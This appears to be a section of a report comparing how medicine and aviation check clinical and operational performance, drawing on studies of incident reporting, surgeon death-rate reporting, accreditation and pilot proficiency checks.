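A registry counts complications much better than a conference does, but a count doesn't explain why a particular patient bled to death. The people who were there can often say which alarm nobody heard or which instrument was missing from the tray. Pediatrics Nationwide's *Combining Quality Measures to Improve Surgical Outcomes* (2017) describes weekly conferences in children's surgery that cover complications in any patient, including those who don't qualify for the registry. The surgeons changed the stock of medicines and the contents of equipment carts as a result, and they report that repeat complications became less common.

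Conferences also teach young doctors how to talk about mistakes. Liu (2005) argues that doctors avoid the subject partly because they seldom hear it discussed in training, and that the conference is a good place to start. Trainees seem to trust it. One study in the review by Steel and colleagues found that emergency medicine trainees were more likely to take an error or near miss to the conference than to the hospital's reporting system. Pierluissi and colleagues observed a low rate of open discussion at the conferences they visited, which weakens Liu's argument for those conferences but doesn't refute it. A conference could teach candour well if its leaders spoke openly about mistakes.

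It's much harder to tell whether conferences save lives. Joseph and colleagues conclude that they reduce deaths, and five of the studies in their review looked at death rates. But this evidence is observational, so other changes at the same hospitals could explain the improvement, and Joseph and colleagues call the research on patient outcomes "very limited".

Steel and colleagues asked whether standardising conferences makes them work better. They found 16 relevant studies, 13 of them surveys that mostly asked organisers and participants for their opinions, and judged the evidence insufficient to identify the best format. Because they excluded studies that measured patients' health, their review can't show whether conferences prevent deaths. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) say in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* that there is no agreed best format partly because there is no objective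 measure of success.

Twelve of the studies that Steel and colleagues reviewed gave education as an aim, and twelve gave quality improvement. Several found that the two aims conflict. A good teaching case is often unusual, while a hospital that wants to reduce harm should probably spend most of its time on the injuries that happen every week.

### The incident report

Incident reports are supposed to catch those everyday injuries. A nurse who finds a patient on the floor, for instance, fills in a form describing what happened, the effect on the patient and the likely cause. Patient safety staff read the form and decide whether to investigate. Medicare requires hospitals to track injuries from care and analyse their causes, but lets them decide how.

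The main national evidence on incident reports comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). In 2010 it published a study of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and other reviewers searched the patients' records for signs of injury, and physicians then examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 harm events, which are injuries caused by care rather than illness. About 27 percent of the patients had at least one.

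HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events, and received answers about 293 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that the systems had captured 40 of the 293, or 14 percent. They had captured only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The missed events included four in which patients bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs.

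All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so the gaps in reporting came from how staff used it. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related injuries, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a particular moment, while an infection develops over days and a nurse may have seen dozens like it. Managers at 34 hospitals said they expected staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

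Underreporting also makes the figures hard to interpret. If reports of medication errors double in a year, the hospital may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more conscientious about reporting. Ten of the 34 managers raised this kind of difficulty. Most of them still valued the reports for details that only someone involved could supply.

### What happened to 299 injuries

HHS OIG repeated the record review for 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, its 2022 report, found that 25 percent had suffered harm. For 12 percent of patients the harm was serious, meaning that it prolonged the stay, caused permanent injury, required life-saving treatment or contributed to death. Another 13 percent had only temporary harm. Medication caused 43 percent of the events, for example by making patients delirious. The reviewing physicians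 judged that better care could have prevented 43 percent of all the events, though doctors often disagree about such judgments.

The patients had suffered 299 harm events in total. In 2023, hospitals answered questions about 266 of these, and HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 in a report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, and a memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds figures on what hospitals did next.

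| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Medicare patients in the sample | 770 |
| Harm events in their records | 299 |
| Events about which hospitals replied | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had captured | 94 |
| Captured events with enough information about the response | 48 |
| Events that hospitals investigated | 17 |
| Events that led to a change | 11 |

Hospitals had captured 35 percent of the 266 events and missed 49 percent. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16 percent. The table drops from 94 captured events to 48 because information was missing for the other 46. If hospitals investigated those 46 at the same rate as the 48, they investigated about a third of the events they captured. The changes that followed included staff training and closer monitoring.

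A hospital may learn more from studying one bad infection thoroughly than from ten hurried inquiries, so a fairly low rate of investigation isn't necessarily a failing. But hospitals can sensibly choose what to investigate only from the events they know about, and hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm.

Even these figures may overstate how well the hospitals captured injuries, because the reviewers relied on written records and could not count injuries that left no trace in them. The figures could also be too low, because the hospitals answered about five years after the patients went home, and some may have captured events that they could no longer find.

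Teaching hospitals missed 62 percent of patient harm and other hospitals missed 46 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. HHS OIG suggested that harm may be harder to recognise in teaching hospitals because they provide more complex care. Trainees at teaching hospitals have to hold morbidity and mortality conferences, but these evidently didn't raise detection to the level of other hospitals.

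### "Not harm"

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospital staff gave for the missed events. Staff saw 46 percent of the events as known complications or side effects, a normal part of treatment, rather than as harm. For another 20 percent, they could not separate the injury from the patient's illness. Another 16 percent were of a type the hospital didn't normally record, as some hospitals wanted reports only of death or serious injury. Staff conceded that their systems should have caught 8 percent, and another 4 percent came to light only after the patient had gone home.

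The staff had some reason not to report every expected side effect. Some patients who take blood thinners will bleed even if the doctor chose the right drug and dose, and HHS OIG's own physicians judged 56 percent of the harm events unpreventable. If nurses had to fill in a form for every expected side effect, they would have less time for patients, and the important reports might be harder to find.

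But a hospital that doesn't count its expected complications can't tell whether it has more of them than it should. If 2 percent of patients on a drug bleed at most hospitals but 6 percent do at one, each case at that hospital will still look like a known side effect. The hospital could discover a problem with its dosing only by comparing its rate with the rates elsewhere. Codman's cards would have given each hospital its own rate to compare.

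HHS OIG's main remedy is a common definition of harm, since an event that staff must report at one hospital may not count at another. This would make hospitals easier to compare, but it would do less about nurses who have no time to fill in the form or who assume that somebody else has done it. Managers in the 2012 study suspected that these were common reasons for not reporting.

### Reports to the authorities

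Hospitals must report some harm events to outside authorities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires reports of certain infections. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required reports of specified events, usually the most serious. Of the 94 events hospitals had captured, 15 had to be reported under one or both sets of rules, but they reported only 5 of these.

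The hospitals reported four of the nine infections covered by federal rules and one of the eight events covered by state rules. Two events fell under both sets of rules. Two of the unreported events had contributed to deaths. In one, a patient with dying bowel tissue had waited five days for surgery, and hospital staff later could not confirm whether they had told the state.

These are small numbers, and HHS OIG attributes some of the failures to report to confusion. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it. The physicians who reviewed the record found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. But the hospital had a reason to prefer its own conclusion, since an infection that developed after admission would have counted against it.

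### From 86 percent to 49

The 2008 and 2018 figures for the share of events that hospitals missed come from studies that measured different things, but HHS OIG's memorandum describes the fall from 86 percent to 49 percent as a sign of improvement.

In its 2012 report, HHS OIG counted an event as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, including specialised systems for infections or medication errors. It treated medical record reviews as a separate method, although 18 of the 34 managers it interviewed said their hospitals used them. In its 2025 study, it counted an event as captured if the hospital had found it by any form of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that record reviews flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent.

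Without the events that record reviews flagged, about 43 of the 94 remain, or 16 percent of the 266, which is close to the 14 percent of 2008. The true figure for incident reports could be higher, because staff may have reported some of the events that record reviews also flagged, or lower, because the 43 include events that only the monitoring systems picked up.

The newer study also had a category for unclear cases, which the older one lacked. Depending on how those cases are counted, hospitals captured 35 to 51 percent of the harm. They may well have become better at noticing it, particularly with automated alerts, but comparing the 86 percent missed in the older study with the 49 percent missed in the newer one can't establish that. HHS OIG later wrote more carefully, on its overview page *Adverse Events*, that hospitals "may have improved". On the same page, it warns against directly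 comparing the 27 percent of patients harmed in 2008 with the 25 percent in 2018, because the methods and the Medicare population had changed.

Inspectors could press hospitals to look harder for harm. In 2012 the accreditors told HHS OIG that they examined how a hospital collected its reports only if they came across evidence of a problem. The government has since given inspectors new guidance on judging hospitals' efforts to improve. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that CMS make sure inspectors prioritized the rule on tracking harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed that November without being carried out.

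## Who outside the hospital checks clinical work, and does it help?

The surgeon whose gallbladder patient died needs a state licence to practise, and the hospital has to satisfy outside inspectors before Medicare will pay it. But it's very unclear whether the licensing board or the inspectors would notice if this surgeon's patients died twice as often as expected.

### Licences and inspections

A state licensing board can end a doctor's career, but it mostly waits for complaints, or for reports from hospitals, insurers and courts. To renew a licence, a doctor typically pays a fee, discloses any recent trouble with the law or an employer, and confirms some hours of continuing education. The board doesn't ask how the doctor's patients have done. It relies heavily on hospitals to report bad doctors, but they seem reluctant to.

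About three-quarters of American hospitals pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them, and a state agency inspects the rest (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*). The Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months and state inspectors visit every year, both unannounced. They see much of the hospital at work, but they focus more on whether it has the right staff, equipment and procedures than on how patients fare.

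A private accreditor depends on fees from the hospitals it judges, and a hospital that finds one accreditor too strict can hire another. A hospital that fails an inspection can lose its Medicare income. Many hospitals would have to close without that money, so inspectors usually settle for a written plan to correct the faults.

Medicare measures results more directly, by calculating hospitals' death and readmission rates from billing records. It publishes these rates, and since 2012 it has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. But the figures cover a limited list of conditions and treat each hospital as a whole, so the deaths of one surgeon's patients would not stand out.

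Since 2012, British doctors have had to renew their licences, normally every five years, through a process called revalidation. Each doctor has a yearly appraisal and brings evidence to it, including reviews of their work, complaints, and comments from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, usually at the same organisation, then advises the national regulator, the General Medical Council, whether to renew the licence. Some of this evidence concerns real patients, but the doctor gathers most of it and an insider judges it.

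The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and other services in England, comes closer to external audit. Its inspectors watch care, interview patients and staff, and look at results such as death rates. The CQC can restrict or close a service, and it can prosecute. But it rates services rather than individual doctors, and some hospitals have waited years between inspections. Two reviews in 2024 found that the CQC had lost much of its credibility because of its failings. Pulse's *CQC to be given new powers and more time to initiate proceedings* reports that the government plans to give it five years instead of three to bring a case over unsafe care. The government also wants the CQC to take over England's safety investigator, but only once the CQC has improved.

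| | Independent? | Routine? | Looks at actual care? | Can compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing board | Partly, since doctors lead most boards | No | Only after a complaint or report | Yes |
| US private accreditation | Partly, since hospitals pay | Yes | Some, but little on results | Yes, through Medicare |
| US state survey | Yes | Yes | Some, but little on results | Yes, through Medicare |
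| British revalidation | Partly, since an insider advises | Yes | Partly, from evidence the doctor gathers | Yes |
| CQC | Yes | Unevenly | Yes, by service | Yes |

### Breast X-rays and cervical smears

Some parts of medicine have much stricter outside checks, and two of the strictest in the United States concern cancer screening. Under a 1992 law, a clinic can't legally offer mammograms without a certificate from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a state acting for it, and the FDA can suspend that certificate. Outside radiologists periodically examine a sample of the clinic's X-rays. An inspector also visits every year and checks image quality with a phantom, a block of plastic containing specks and fibres that imitate the signs of cancer. If too few of these show up in the image, the clinic has to fix the problem.

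These checks are better at finding faulty machines than poor radiologists. A radiologist must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified, and the clinic must find out whether the patients it flagged had cancer. But the clinic's own doctors analyse those results, and the inspector mainly checks that they did. A radiologist who misses twice as many cancers as average could therefore work for years at a clinic with a perfect inspection record.

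Congress went further with the people who read cervical smears. In 1987, newspapers reported that overworked staff at some laboratories had missed cancers, and the next year Congress required every reader to take a regular test. The government didn't start testing nationwide until 2005. Each year, readers get two hours to classify ten slides and need 90 percent to pass. They fail if they call a cancer or a serious precancerous change normal. People who fail twice need more training, and someone else must recheck their slides in the meantime. After a third failure, they must stop reading smears until they have retrained and passed.

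A test of ten slides gives only a rough measure of a reader's accuracy. If every slide counted equally and nine correct answers were enough to pass, a reader who is right 80 percent of the time would pass 38 percent of the time, and one who is right 95 percent of the time would fail about 9 percent of the time. People may also take more care over a test than over routine slides at the end of the week.

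Still, a test can reveal a careless reader sooner than ordinary work can, because the examiners choose the slides. Nearly all smears in ordinary work are normal, so it could take a very long time to discover the cancers a careless reader has missed. A test can include several slides that the examiners already know are abnormal.

### Sending the chart to a stranger

A surgeon from elsewhere can review another surgeon's real cases, since nobody can test surgeons with prepared operations. *How participation in surgical mortality audit impacts surgical practice* (Lui, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works in Queensland, whose audit is part of a scheme covering Australia and New Zealand. When a patient dies under a surgeon's care, the surgeon completes a form about the case, even if there was no operation. Another surgeon assesses the form without knowing the names of the patient,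 the surgeon or the hospital. If that assessor has doubts or needs more information, a second assessor from the same specialty reads the hospital record.

From 2007 to 2015, the audit covered 7,444 deaths, and 909 of them (12 percent) went to the second stage. For the rest, the assessor relied on the account of the surgeon whose patient had died.

The audit can't make anyone change. Its findings on a case go only to the surgeon concerned, and the law prevents everyone else from obtaining them. Lui and colleagues think this secrecy is key to surgeons' cooperation, which is plausible. But it also means a hospital may never learn that outsiders have repeatedly criticised one of its surgeons.

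In 2015 Lui and colleagues asked all 919 surgeons in Queensland about the audit, and 184 replied. Of the 149 who had taken part in it, 39 percent said it had affected how they practised. Surgeons seem to have learned more from assessing other surgeons' cases than from having their own assessed. Among those who had assessed cases, 45 percent said it had influenced their practice, compared with 19 percent of those who had received feedback. Only 13 percent had noticed any change at a hospital, and the same share saw drawbacks, such as extra work and a reluctance to operate on risky patients. These figures are only a rough guide because four-fifths of the surgeons did not reply.

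A German network puts more weight on comparing hospitals. Its 75 members want to reduce deaths from sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The German Quality Network Sepsis* (Schwarzkopf, Rüddel and colleagues, 2018) describes how each hospital sends its billing data every three months to an outside company, which calculates the hospital's death rate, adjusted for about 50 risk factors. The hospitals have agreed to publish these rates after two years. They also receive a list of their patients with each one's predicted risk of dying, so that doctors can start by reviewing the records of patients who died despite a low predicted risk. That seems a better way to choose cases than leaving the choice to whoever organises the morbidity and mortality conference.

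If a hospital's death rate looks high, the network offers to send doctors from other hospitals to review its care, but the hospital can refuse. Schwarzkopf and colleagues described a plan to evaluate the network and had no results yet. An earlier German project, which relied on intensive care departments in 42 hospitals to lead the changes, failed to reduce deaths. Staff blamed a lack of time and support from managers.

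### Bristol

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies were dying after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in the west of England. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, became alarmed and began collecting figures. He raised his concerns with senior colleagues over several years, but the operations continued. In January 1995 some staff met to discuss whether a complex operation on a young child, Joshua Loveday, should go ahead the next day. The operation went ahead, and he died. A public inquiry, which reported in 2001, estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit.

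The surgeons at Bristol kept records of their own results and contributed to a national register, but the register was anonymous, so nobody could use it to identify Bristol's results. The government funded the unit as a specialist centre through an advisory group, which assumed that the local health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was monitoring the results. The college assumed that the advisory group or the hospital was doing it. The inquiry concluded that there was no outside system for monitoring the quality of care.

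An outsider with a duty to read the figures could have acted years earlier with the data Bristol already had. The surgeons and managers had strong reasons to hope that the deaths were due to bad luck or unusually sick patients. Those explanations are sometimes correct, but someone without a stake in the answer needs to check them.

The inquiry recommended publishing results for individual consultants (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). Progress was slow. According to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, the *Guardian* had to use freedom-of-information law to publish some heart surgery results in 2006. The National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013.

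### New York's heart surgeons

New York had started much earlier, in 1989. After its health commissioner noticed large differences between hospitals in heart surgery death rates, the state began collecting data on every coronary bypass, an operation that takes blood around a blocked artery in the heart. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, the state gave the results to the *New York Times* in 1990 with numbers in place of the hospitals' names. The names came out the next day. After a lawsuit, the state had to release figures for individual surgeons too.

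A raw death rate would be unfair to a surgeon who takes the sickest patients, so the state adjusts for risk. A formula estimates each patient's chance of death from age, illnesses and heart function, and the sum of these chances is the surgeon's expected number of deaths. If a surgeon has 12 deaths when the formula predicts 10, and the state average is 3 percent, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 12/10 × 3, or 3.6 percent.

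*The decline in coronary artery bypass graft surgery mortality* covers all 57,187 patients who had the operation in New York between 1989 and 1992. The adjusted death rate fell over that period from 4.17 to 2.45 percent, a drop of 41 percent. It fell by 60 percent among patients of surgeons who did no more than 50 operations a year and by 34 percent among patients of those who did over 150. Some patients had moved from less busy surgeons to busier ones, but too few to explain the decline.

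But deaths were falling elsewhere too. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), found that the adjusted death rate in Massachusetts, which did not publish results, fell by 42 percent between 1990 and 1994. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), found that deaths among older bypass patients fell faster in New York than nationally between 1987 and 1992, by 33 percent compared with 19 percent. If New York would otherwise have followed the national trend, more than half of its improvement would have happened anyway.

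Critics' more serious objection is that surgeons could improve their figures by turning away patients who were likely to die. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey in which 66 percent of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less willing to do a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published deaths from bypasses but not from repairs of torn aortas.

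Surgeons' survey answers may differ from what they do. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes how David Dranove and three other economists tested the charge with national data from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had both started publishing results, with the other states. They included nearly all older Americans who had a heart attack, so they could see what happened to patients who never had surgery. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Sicker patients had fewer heart procedures of all kinds and more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. The economists concluded that publication had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

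Peterson and colleagues disagreed, finding that older New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack and that fewer residents left the state for the operation. Both studies could be right, since surgeons could have done more operations overall while refusing more of the very sick. The economists' study is the better test of whether the sickest patients lost out, but its main result can't separate New York from Pennsylvania, and it covers only the first few years. Some states have since excluded from their figures patients whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood after a heart attack, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became more willing to treat them.

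If publishing ratings did save lives, it probably wasn't by helping patients choose. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* (2006) reports on a study of 31 New York hospitals. Patients of highly rated surgeons or hospitals were about half as likely to die as patients of poorly rated ones, yet there was no sign that patients used the ratings. Surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to leave the profession, which may have protected patients if those surgeons really were worse.

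### Five deaths in a hundred operations

Ratings can easily pick out the wrong surgeons. Suppose a surgeon does 100 operations, and an average surgeon would have 2 deaths. An auditor has to choose how many deaths should set off an alarm. If deaths occur independently, the chance of exactly k deaths when the auditor expects m is approximately:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The value of m is 2 for an average surgeon and 4 for a surgeon with double the death rate. Adding up the chances of reaching each threshold gives these results.

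| Alarm sounds at | Average surgeon sets it off | Surgeon with double the death rate sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 deaths | 14% | 57% |
| 5 deaths | 5% | 37% |
| 6 deaths | 2% | 21% |
| 7 deaths | under 1% | 11% |

An alarm set at 5 deaths falsely flags about 5 percent of average surgeons and misses nearly two-thirds of surgeons whose patients die twice as often. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches more of these surgeons but nearly triples the false alarms.

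The result looks worse still when most surgeons are competent. If 50 of 1,000 surgeons had double the usual death rate, an alarm set at 5 deaths would catch about 19 of them, but it would also flag about 50 average surgeons. Roughly seven in ten of the flagged surgeons would be average surgeons who had bad luck.

Surgeons often do fewer than 100 of a given operation. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, analysed the figures that British surgeons had published. A typical bowel cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and the average death rate was 3 percent. If such surgeons had triple the average death rate, the published figures would identify only about 20 percent of them. In thyroid surgery, where fewer than one patient in a thousand dies, a surgeon with five times the normal death rate could well retire undetected.

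Surgeons who do common or dangerous operations are easier to judge by their death rates. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) reports that, over three years, about three-quarters of English heart surgeons did enough operations for a reasonable check, compared with only 17 percent of bowel cancer surgeons. Heart surgery, which New York had chosen, is one of the few specialties in which counting deaths can work.

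An auditor who waits for 500 operations could catch roughly 85 percent of surgeons with double the usual death rate, with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms. By then, about 20 of such a surgeon's patients would have died, 10 more than average. Combining the results of a whole hospital is quicker but can hide the surgeon at fault. If one surgeon in a group of ten has double the usual death rate, the group's expected deaths over 1,000 operations rise only from 20 to 22.

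Counting an outcome more common than death is a much better way to detect surgeons with unusually poor results. If 20 percent of patients normally have a complication, an alarm set at 27 complications in 100 operations would falsely flag about 6 percent of surgeons with the normal rate and almost always flag a surgeon with double that rate. But the count has to be honest, and the Michigan urologists had reported only 14 percent of their complications to their own conference. Someone like the registry's reviewer would need to do the counting.

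Whatever auditors count, an alarm should start an inquiry. British audits often use two thresholds. Understanding Uncertainty's *Is it fair that a single bad outcome should label a surgeon* explains that an average surgeon would have an "alert" result less than 2.5 percent of the time and an "alarm" result less than 0.1 percent of the time. In very safe kinds of surgery, a single death can trigger an alert. That isn't necessarily unfair as long as the investigation is fair and nobody treats the alert as a verdict, since most surgeons in those fields never expect to lose a patient.

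### Does inspection help patients?

Outside inspectors might make a whole hospital safer even without reliable figures on each surgeon. Lam and colleagues compared accredited hospitals with state-inspected hospitals, using 4.2 million admissions of older patients to 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones. This difference was too uncertain to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4 percent in both groups.

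Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for the medical conditions, but patients gave state-inspected hospitals slightly better ratings. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had about the same death rates as those accredited by its competitors. Every hospital in the study was inspected, so these results don't prove that inspection is useless, but they do suggest that hospitals buy little extra safety when they pay for a private accreditor.

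Pellegrini (2019), in a reply published by the American College of Surgeons, objected that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is meant to improve. He cited 170 statistical studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 had favourable results. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* also found that most studies of patients' health were favourable, but the comparisons linking accreditation to fewer deaths came only from American and Danish schemes. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant benefit in Mexico.

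*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (2017), by Barnett, Olenski and Jena, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during Joint Commission inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Patients don't know when the inspectors are coming, so the two groups should be much alike. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of the patients admitted in inspection weeks died, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. After adjustment the difference was 0.12 percentage points, and in major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

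That would mean roughly 300 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections, though the true number could be from a couple of dozen to more than 500. To check whether this was luck, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates gave a bigger fall in deaths than 99.5 percent of the shuffles. They couldn't say what staff had done differently, since infections and the other safety measures they examined didn't change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. If the effect is real, hospitals can give slightly safer care than usual, but they apparently don't keep it up after an occasional visit.

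Direct experiments on inspection are rare. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found only two suitable studies for its review *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (2016). In one, researchers randomly assigned 20 South African public hospitals to an accreditation programme or a comparison group. Compliance with the programme's standards rose from 48 to 78 percent in the hospitals that took part and stayed at 43 percent in the others. But on eight measures of the quality of care, the typical gain was only 2.4 percent. In the other study, inspections in England aimed at reducing MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, did not speed up a decline in infections that had already begun. Cochrane rated the certainty of both findings as very low.

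There is far more evidence for measuring clinicians' work and telling them the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomised trials, mostly of doctors and mostly about prescribing or ordering tests. Across the trials that compared feedback with no feedback, feedback raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Half of the individual results fell between no improvement and 8.6 points. These are modest gains in what doctors do, which may or may not make patients healthier.

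Feedback seemed to work better when it showed doctors their own results rather than their team's, when it compared them with top performers, and when it included a plan for improvement. It also seemed to work better when it came from a respected colleague whom the doctor already knew. A hospital can combine this with external review by letting outsiders measure a surgeon's results and having a trusted colleague discuss them with the surgeon.

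### What medicine lacks

Outsiders regularly check doctors' credentials and hospitals' procedures, and they calculate death rates for whole hospitals. They seldom measure how well a particular clinician treats patients and then require a change if the results are poor. People who read cervical smears in the United States face a check like that every year, and New York's heart surgeons face something close to it. Most American doctors, including gallbladder surgeons, don't. Counting deaths wouldn't be enough to check gallbladder surgeons, because so few patients die after a routine gallbladder operation.

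## How are pilots, airlines and aircraft checked?

An airline captain in the United States must pass regular tests to keep flying passengers, which is more than most surgeons have to do. But the examiner usually works for the captain's airline, and other parts of aviation rely on insiders even more. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves these insiders, inspects their work and can overrule them. The quality of its oversight varies a great deal.

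### Testing the pilots

A captain must have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly, according to the federal rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. Within the past six months, they must also have either passed a check or completed an approved simulator course. First officers are checked less often, and many large airlines follow an alternative FAA-approved programme with its own timetable.

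Pilots usually take the proficiency check in a simulator, where the examiner may make an engine fail during take-off or force the pilot to abandon a landing at the last moment. A pilot who fails can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed. Most pilots will never lose an engine on take-off in a real airliner, so their ordinary flights show little about how they would cope. The simulator lets the examiner choose hard cases, as the slide test does for people who read cervical smears.

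Captains must also pass a check on a real flight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Line checks* requires one every 12 months, including at least one trip over a typical part of the airline's routes. Captains know they are being watched, so they may fly more carefully than usual.

Both tests depend on the check pilot who gives them. The preamble to the FAA's rule *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes check pilots as people the agency has approved to judge other pilots' knowledge and skill. They decide whether a pilot is ready to leave training, and later whether that pilot still meets the standard. Most are senior pilots at the same airline. Every two years, a check pilot must conduct a check in front of an FAA inspector or an airline employee whom the FAA has designated as an examiner.

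A captain's examiner may be a colleague, just as a surgeon's peer reviewer is. The FAA allows this because it doesn't employ nearly enough inspectors to test every airline pilot. A 2024 rule confirmed that experienced pilots who can't pass a medical examination may still give checks, provided the flight doesn't need them as crew. One company that supported the rule told the FAA that keeping check pilots for longer would reduce the work of the agency's local office.

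The airline's check pilots have much less freedom than a hospital's reviewers, though. The FAA prescribes the manoeuvres in the test and how accurately the pilot must fly them. Every captain takes the test whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the airline can't use a captain who hasn't passed.

### Supervising the airline

The airline needs a licence too, called an operating certificate. To get one, it must satisfy the FAA about its managers, manuals, training and maintenance, then show on trial flights that it can follow its own procedures. An FAA office then monitors the airline by examining its records, watching its training and inspecting its aircraft. Under federal regulations (eCFR), an FAA inspector who shows credentials must get "free and uninterrupted access" to the cockpit. The FAA can fine an airline, restrict its operations or revoke its certificate.

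Inspectors can get too close to an airline they have supervised for years. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its aircraft. The FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline let Southwest keep flying passengers on those aircraft while it completed the inspections. Two other FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid a $7.5 million penalty. The Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative" relationship between the FAA office and the airline. Licensing boards led by doctors have a similar weakness, but in aviation the law didn't create it.

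Inspectors see a tiny fraction of flights, so since 2018 the FAA has required airlines to look for hazards themselves through a safety management system. An airline must set a safety policy and name the people responsible for it, assess risks before changing how it operates, measure whether its precautions are working, and train its staff to take part.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American crashes. Its accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, monitors its own safety. PSA tracks the rate per 10,000 flights of events such as emergencies and take-offs abandoned at high speed, so that it can compare one month with another. A rise in the rate can trigger a formal risk assessment. The airline runs the whole process but invites the local FAA office to its regular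 safety meetings, whereas few hospitals would let a state inspector sit in on a morbidity and mortality conference.

### Reading the flight recorders

Airlines get some of their best safety information from recorders on the aircraft, which log speed, altitude, engine power, control positions and much else during a flight. After the flight, software searches the data for signs of trouble, such as a steep descent close to the ground or a warning of another aircraft nearby. In the United States this monitoring is voluntary, but most large airlines do it.

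Monitoring flight-recorder data can catch an event even if the pilot didn't notice it or would rather not mention it. Hospital staff often don't report injuries they consider normal, but a flight recorder stores its measurements whether or not anyone considers them normal. People still have to decide which measurements matter, and the software detects only the kinds of events its programmers specified.

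Airlines own their flight data. The FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate violations. Airlines also send data to a national programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), where a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and looks for patterns. According to the NTSB, the programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. PSA compares its figures with those of other carriers every month, though new data take three to six months to appear.

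Pilots also submit their own accounts through a similar scheme at each airline. At PSA, a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reads them. It resembles a peer review committee in some ways, but includes the regulator and the union as well as the employer.

### Auditing the regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems. ICAO publishes a score for each country. Like hospital accreditation, these audits mostly examine how the regulator is organised, so a good score doesn't prove that the country's airlines fly safely.

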